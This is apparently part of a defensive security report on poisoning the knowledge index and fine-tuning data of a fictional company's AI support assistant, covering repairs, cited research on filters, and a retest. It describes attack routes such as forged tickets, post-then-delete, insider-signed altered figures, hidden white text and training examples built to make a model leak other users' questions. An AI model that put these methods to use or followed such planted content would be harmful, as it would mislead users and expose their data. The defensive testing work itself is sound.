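> Not tested: The tester used no hostile text and made no false statements about real products. The result does not show how often a false ticket would outrank Brindlecote's own documents, or whether the assistant would follow hidden instructions. The tester did not search existing tickets for earlier abuse.
>
> Classification: OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, vector and embedding weaknesses; CWE-501. The route would enable MITRE ATLAS AML.T0070.
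>
> Evidence: Register entries for the five tickets and the 30 withheld codes, stored chunks with their indexing times, search logs from both accounts, saved answers, and the connector log for the two reads after deletion.
>
> Owner: Head of support, with the data team.

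## Repairing the route and testing it again

Brindlecote has to put an effective check on the upload page, the support tickets and the forum. Several kinds of check are available, listed below in roughly the order a document reaches them. Most can be tested with harmless probes.

### Who sent it and where it came from

The first check is whether the text comes from an authenticated source, meaning an account or system whose identity the operator has verified. This keeps strangers off routes meant for staff or suppliers. A public route has to accept outsiders, but requiring sign-in lets the operator limit how many chats count from each account. If the limit were five, an attacker who needs 2,200 rated chats a quarter would have to open 440 accounts. The operator does lose feedback from people who won't sign in. The tester can submit one half of a matched pair from an approved account and the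 other from an unapproved one, and can also check that a sixth chat from one account never reaches the exports.

The next check uses a record of where a text came from and what happened to it. RAND's guide *Data Provenance* lists digital signatures, hashes and metadata among the ways to verify documents. Hashes, which work like checksums, can reveal split-view poisoning, and OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* recommends them for dataset entries.

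In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested a filter on a system that answered questions about UK building standards. The filter withheld text from any document not on a list of approved documents and their hashes. Without defences, five planted passages per question put the attacker's value into 33 of 150 answers. In the main set-up, the filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean data, though a variant lost 32 percentage points.

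The filter acted only when the system searched. The software had also built a graph of the things its documents mention, and the filter couldn't check the graph's descriptions because they carried no record of their origin. When Yingyan He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model for 14 of 16 questions through those descriptions, the same way the poison had. The operator therefore has to apply the list before indexing. Someone also has to approve every new edition, because neither a genuine amendment nor a forged one would match the old hashes.

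To test this check, the tester gets a probe approved, changes one sentence and submits it again. The new version should wait for a new approval. On Brindlecote's upload page, the tester repeats the false-date test, and the index should now show the upload date.

### When a trusted account is compromised

A valid signature shows which account sent a document, but not whether the document is true or who was using the account. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, puts this formally. Let A be an insider with a valid signing key and D a defence that checks signatures but not content. Then the attack success rate (ASR) is the same as with no defence at all:

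ASR(A, D) = ASR(A, no defence).

The proof is that the insider can change a number and sign the altered document with the valid key, and D will admit it. Someone who has stolen the key can do the same. At Brindlecote, anyone with the translation agency's password could put a false descaling interval into a manual, and the shared drive would accept it.

Screens that compare meanings often miss a changed number. When Patil raised a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000, the two versions had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical. RAGShield instead extracts each amount, works out what it refers to and compares it with other documents. It detected all 430 manipulations that Patil generated from US tax documents, while embedding-based methods missed 79–90% of them.

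This kind of check needs patterns written for the subject (120 for tax and benefits) and another document that gives the right figure. It may also flag a genuine change, such as a new refund period, because it contradicts every older document. Patil's system allows for this with a schedule of expected updates.

A tester can try such a check with made-up facts about an invented product, which avoids false statements about anything real. For example, two approved documents give the weight of an invented bread bin's lid as 412 grams, and a third, from the agency's account, gives it as 530 grams. The check should hold the third document even though it comes from a legitimate source.

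### Limits on who can retrieve it

A text that passes these checks doesn't have to be visible to everyone. Brindlecote already hides tickets from customers, and it could show an uploaded repair guide only to the customer who sent it until somebody approves the guide. This limits the damage from a bad document without keeping it out of the index.

Okta, which sells identity software, warns in *How to Secure RAG Workflows* against relying only on the AI agent's own credentials. The search has to apply the permissions of the person asking, because otherwise an assistant with access to everything can pass restricted text to anyone. To check this, the tester searches for the probe and requests it by ID from both an account inside the permitted group and one outside it.

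Restrictions can prevent some useful answers, because some people no longer see a helpful document and a filter applied after the search may leave too few results. Fetching more candidates before filtering reduces the second problem but requires more computation per search.

### Screening, quarantine and human review

AWS describes two steps for screening the text itself. The first converts each file to a PDF, renders the pages as images and reads the text back from them, which removes white text on a white background, macros and embedded files. The second measures how confidently software can identify the document's language, since encoded text usually scores low. AWS suggests 85% as a possible threshold below which a person should review the document.

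To test the conversion step, the tester submits a file with one marker in visible text and another in white text on a white background. Only the visible marker should reach the index. To test a screen that looks for hostile text, Brindlecote can add a rule that flags any document containing an agreed harmless phrase, much as antivirus software flags the harmless EICAR file. If a document containing the phrase stays out, the screen is running and its decisions take effect.

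Screening also makes mistakes and takes time. Munir and colleagues built a filter that checks retrieved passages before they reach the model. It cut the success rate of a poisoning attack from 64–87% to 3–14% on three question sets. Accuracy was still 2 to 16 points lower than without an attack, partly because the filter removed good evidence. The default version adds about 12 milliseconds to each question. Checking documents with a language model made the filter more robust against attackers who reworded their texts, but added 16 to 19 seconds.

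Designers also have to decide what happens when a check doesn't return a verdict. The language-model check by Munir and colleagues fails open, meaning it keeps any document it can't assess, so an outage never prevents the user from getting an answer. An admission check on outsiders' text should normally fail closed and hold the document. The tester can switch off the checker in the test index and submit a probe to see whether it is held or admitted.

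Quarantine keeps held documents in a separate store that the index can't read. In the AWS example, flagged files go to a second storage area for review. An operator who copies this design must make sure the files also leave the first area, because the index reads from there. The tester searches the index for a quarantined probe and repeats the search after the next sync.

A human reviewer who knows the subject can catch a plausible false statement that no filter would flag, but this takes time, and AWS considers it infeasible to check every document by hand at scale. Reviewers should see the extracted text as well as the original page, and nobody should approve their own documents. To test the review, the tester has a reviewer approve one document in a matched pair and reject or ignore the other.

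### A deadline for unverified items

Some operators want new text to be searchable before the checks have finished. Xu, Zhou and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (October 2026). New items become visible immediately, but each has a deadline for approval. If the checks approve an item in time, it stays visible. If not, a timer hides it, and a later approval can restore it. The timer runs separately from the checks, so a backlog can't extend the deadline.

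The time E for which an unverified item is visible has an upper limit:

E ≤ T + δ,

where T is the time allowed and δ is the delay before searches stop returning the item. In one database set-up, δ reached about 0.43 seconds in the slower cases, which would stretch a one-second deadline by more than 40%.

The main experiment with real text used 600 newsgroup posts. Xu, Zhou and colleagues added poisoned passages while the checks were far behind and counted how often searches returned them. The figures are medians over five runs.

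| Policy | Poisoned results | When new clean text first appears |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49 | At once |
| Show at once, check later, no deadline | 34 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Show at once, hide after one second if unchecked | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Check first, then show | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |

The deadline helped only during the backlog. When the checks kept up, there were three poisoned results with or without it. The backlog also affected clean text. In a parallel experiment with artificial data, all six new clean items in each run were still unchecked at the deadline and were hidden. Five reappeared, typically after 5.3 seconds, and the sixth was still hidden when the measurement ended.

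The proposal requires approval of both source and content, because a trusted account may be compromised. It assumes that an attacker can't change the timer or the visibility records, and its limit applies to poisoned text only if the checks never approve any. Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested a real detector and found that this condition is hard to meet. The detector caught 125 of 128 poisoned items of the kind they had tuned it for, but only 4 of 64 of another kind, and it refused 65 of 320 clean items. Poisoned items that it approved stayed visible to the end. The experiments measured retrieval but not answers.

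Brindlecote has little need for a deadline because it reads tickets every night and the forum every week, so checking content first would hardly delay anything. A deadline makes more sense for something like a feed of service outages, where an hour-old notice may be worthless. To test a deadline, the tester pauses the checks, submits a probe and searches for it repeatedly until the probe disappears.

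### Deletion that follows the source

The last control removes a text from the index when it disappears from its source, which stops the post-and-delete attack that Trail of Bits described for Ask Astro. The connector has to compare the source with the index regularly, which takes longer than reading only new items. It also needs a safeguard against outages, because a wiki that is briefly offline can look as if all its pages were deleted. Brindlecote's connector therefore pauses and alerts the data team if more than 5% of a source seems to have disappeared overnight.

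The tester repeats the deletion check from the first round, then restores a backup of the test index to see whether the probe returns. Xu, Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping a record of every withdrawn item until no backup contains it, and applying that record whenever someone restores or rebuilds the index.

Recording where each item came from helps when a whole account is compromised. In one experiment, Xu, Zhou and colleagues removed all the poison whether they deleted by source, by batch or by individual item. Collateral removal of clean items was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by item. Deleting individual items works only if the operator knows exactly which ones are bad, so deleting more widely may be safer after a password is stolen.

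### How well screening of training data works

Screening matters even more for a fine-tuning set, because nobody can delete an example from a trained model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend combining filters for poisoned content with auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. They consider this approach significantly underdeveloped.

In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea tested four filters on 100 poisoned and 5,040 ordinary examples in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. Three were detectors of unusual text, which they applied to the questions, the answers, and both together. The fourth was a language model that judged each example's quality, which brought the total to ten settings.

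They scored each setting with F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, and recall (R) is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

A perfect filter has an F1 score of 1, and a filter that finds nothing scores 0. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter can't score well by flagging everything.

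| Setting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector, answers only | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| Same detector, questions and answers | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| Another detector, questions only | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| Language model as judge | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| Third detector, answers only | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The other five settings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half the detector settings found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed about 61%. Furukawa and Oprea set the detectors to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the true share of poison, which a real data team wouldn't know. The missed examples looked like normal, relevant training data and contained nothing obviously harmful. They were designed to make the trained model reveal other users' questions. In one model, 50 poisoned examples raised the share of questions it reproduced almost word for word from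 2.38% to 8.84%, so a filter that leaves about 60 in the data may not prevent such leaks.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, report much better results for a different kind of poison. Their filter calculates how each example would change the model's final layer if the model trained on it. It then breaks this change down into its 16 strongest directions and measures how evenly they share it. If direction j has the share pⱼ, the score is

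H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) ÷ log 16.

A score near 0 means one direction dominates, and a score near 1 means the change is spread evenly across directions. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, perhaps because they must train the model on both the ordinary task and the hidden response.

GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question sets and four attacks. It also found all of them when they made up as little as 1% of the data, and when the attacker knew how the filter worked. Its F1 ranged from about 0.70 to 0.999, falling below 1 only because it flagged some clean examples as poisoned. On entirely clean data, GradSentry kept 97.17% of the examples on average. It kept more than 99% on three question sets but only 89.36% on the fourth, WebQA.

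The two studies' findings are compatible. All the attacks used to test GradSentry taught a model to add the same misleading message to its answers after a trigger, which strongly affects the final layer. Zhao and colleagues did not test the filter on examples that look like ordinary questions and answers throughout. The filter also requires access to a model's internals, which a company that fine-tunes through someone else's service may not have.

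GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so Brindlecote could screen its 4,000 chats in under four minutes. People could also read all of them, which would take about 67 hours a quarter at a minute per chat. Using harmless chats, the tester can at least check that a chat that a reader rejects stays out of the frozen sample.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a company screens 100,000 clean documents and the screen wrongly flags 1% of them. Reviewers then have to read

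100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 documents,

which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. The next table applies some of the measured rates to the same collection. They come from newsgroup posts and training examples, so they only illustrate the range.

| False-alarm rate | Clean documents sent to review | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (GradSentry, best question sets) | 60 | 3 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50 |
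| 2.83% (GradSentry, average) | 2,830 | 142 |
| 10.64% (GradSentry, WebQA) | 10,640 | 532 |
| 20.3% (detector in the deadline experiments) | about 20,300 | about 1,016 |

False alarms can also make the review worse. If a collection has 100,000 harmless documents and ten hostile ones, a screen that catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless ones sends 1,010 documents to review, and 99% of them are harmless. A reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right, and may soon stop reading carefully.

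An operator should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate before buying a filter. Many published evaluations don't give one. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) compares 21 evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning, and some, including those of FilterRAG, PRA-RAG and SeCon-RAG, don't report the rate. If there is no figure, the operator can run the filter on a few thousand of its own trusted documents and count how many it flags.

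### The retest

Like every round, the retest uses new products, trigger phrases and markers. The tester submits them through the same routes and kinds of account as before, then waits for a full indexing cycle. The batch again includes withheld markers.

The tester must submit both halves of each matched pair, since a crashed connector could otherwise look like a perfect repair. The tester must also submit ordinary documents, since a new rule might admit short, tidy probes and still reject a scanned manual. Yingyan He found a related problem in the answers. Defences with a final fact-checking step met the target for stopping attacks, but did so by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and they lowered accuracy on clean data by up to 74 points. The tester should therefore also repeat a fixed set of everyday questions and count both the correct answers and the refusals.

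Brindlecote agrees to ten new probes per route, in five pairs, and chooses genuine documents that its own staff have approved for the index.

| Route | Repair | Permitted probes that entered | Prohibited probes that entered | Ordinary documents that entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | The connector takes only closed tickets that an agent has marked as reusable, and removes deleted ones every night | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60 of 60 |
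| Upload page | Files wait in quarantine until the product team approves them; the index uses the upload date | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 38 of 40 |
| Product forum | The crawler takes only posts that a moderator has approved; the prompt labels them as forum posts | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60 of 60 |

On the ticket route, the log records the missing mark or the open status as the reason for each refusal. The tester also deletes the five tickets that entered, and all are gone after the next nightly read.

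The upload page blocks what it should, but two genuine repair guides never leave quarantine. Both are scans of old paper manuals, and the conversion step returns an empty page for them. The forum has a more serious gap. One prohibited post entered because the tester edited it after a moderator had approved it, and the crawler accepted the new text based on the earlier approval.

### Closing the finding and repeating the test

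A finding can be closed when all of these conditions hold:

- every prohibited probe stayed out, and a log or setting shows that the new rule was the reason
- every permitted probe and ordinary document entered
- everyday questions still get correct answers about as often as before
- deleted probes left the index
- the operator has dealt with text that entered before the repair
- the live system has the same settings as the test index.

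A new check on tickets does not remove false ones already in the index. Brindlecote therefore rebuilds the ticket part of its index from the source with the new rule switched on, so old tickets enter only if an agent marks them. The tester then sends one permitted and one prohibited ticket to the live index, removes the permitted one after it has entered, and closes the finding. The findings on the upload page and the forum stay open until both routes pass.

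The person who made the repair should not be the one who closes the finding. If managers decide to accept a gap, the report should record it as an accepted risk rather than a closed finding, with a name and a review date. Brindlecote does this for the staff wiki, where it chooses to trust all 320 authors for another year.

A passed test applies only to the system as it was on that day. Brindlecote repeats the relevant part after any of these changes:

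| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New connector | It ignores approval marks or deletions | The full test of that route |
| New parser | It reads text that reviewers don't see | Files with markers in visible and hidden places |
| New or rebuilt index | Permissions disappear or deleted text returns | Searches from both accounts, and deletion |
| New training run | The export contains new chats or skips a filter | A search of the frozen sample for new markers |

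The training check comes round every quarter even if nobody has changed the software, because each run uses new conversations.
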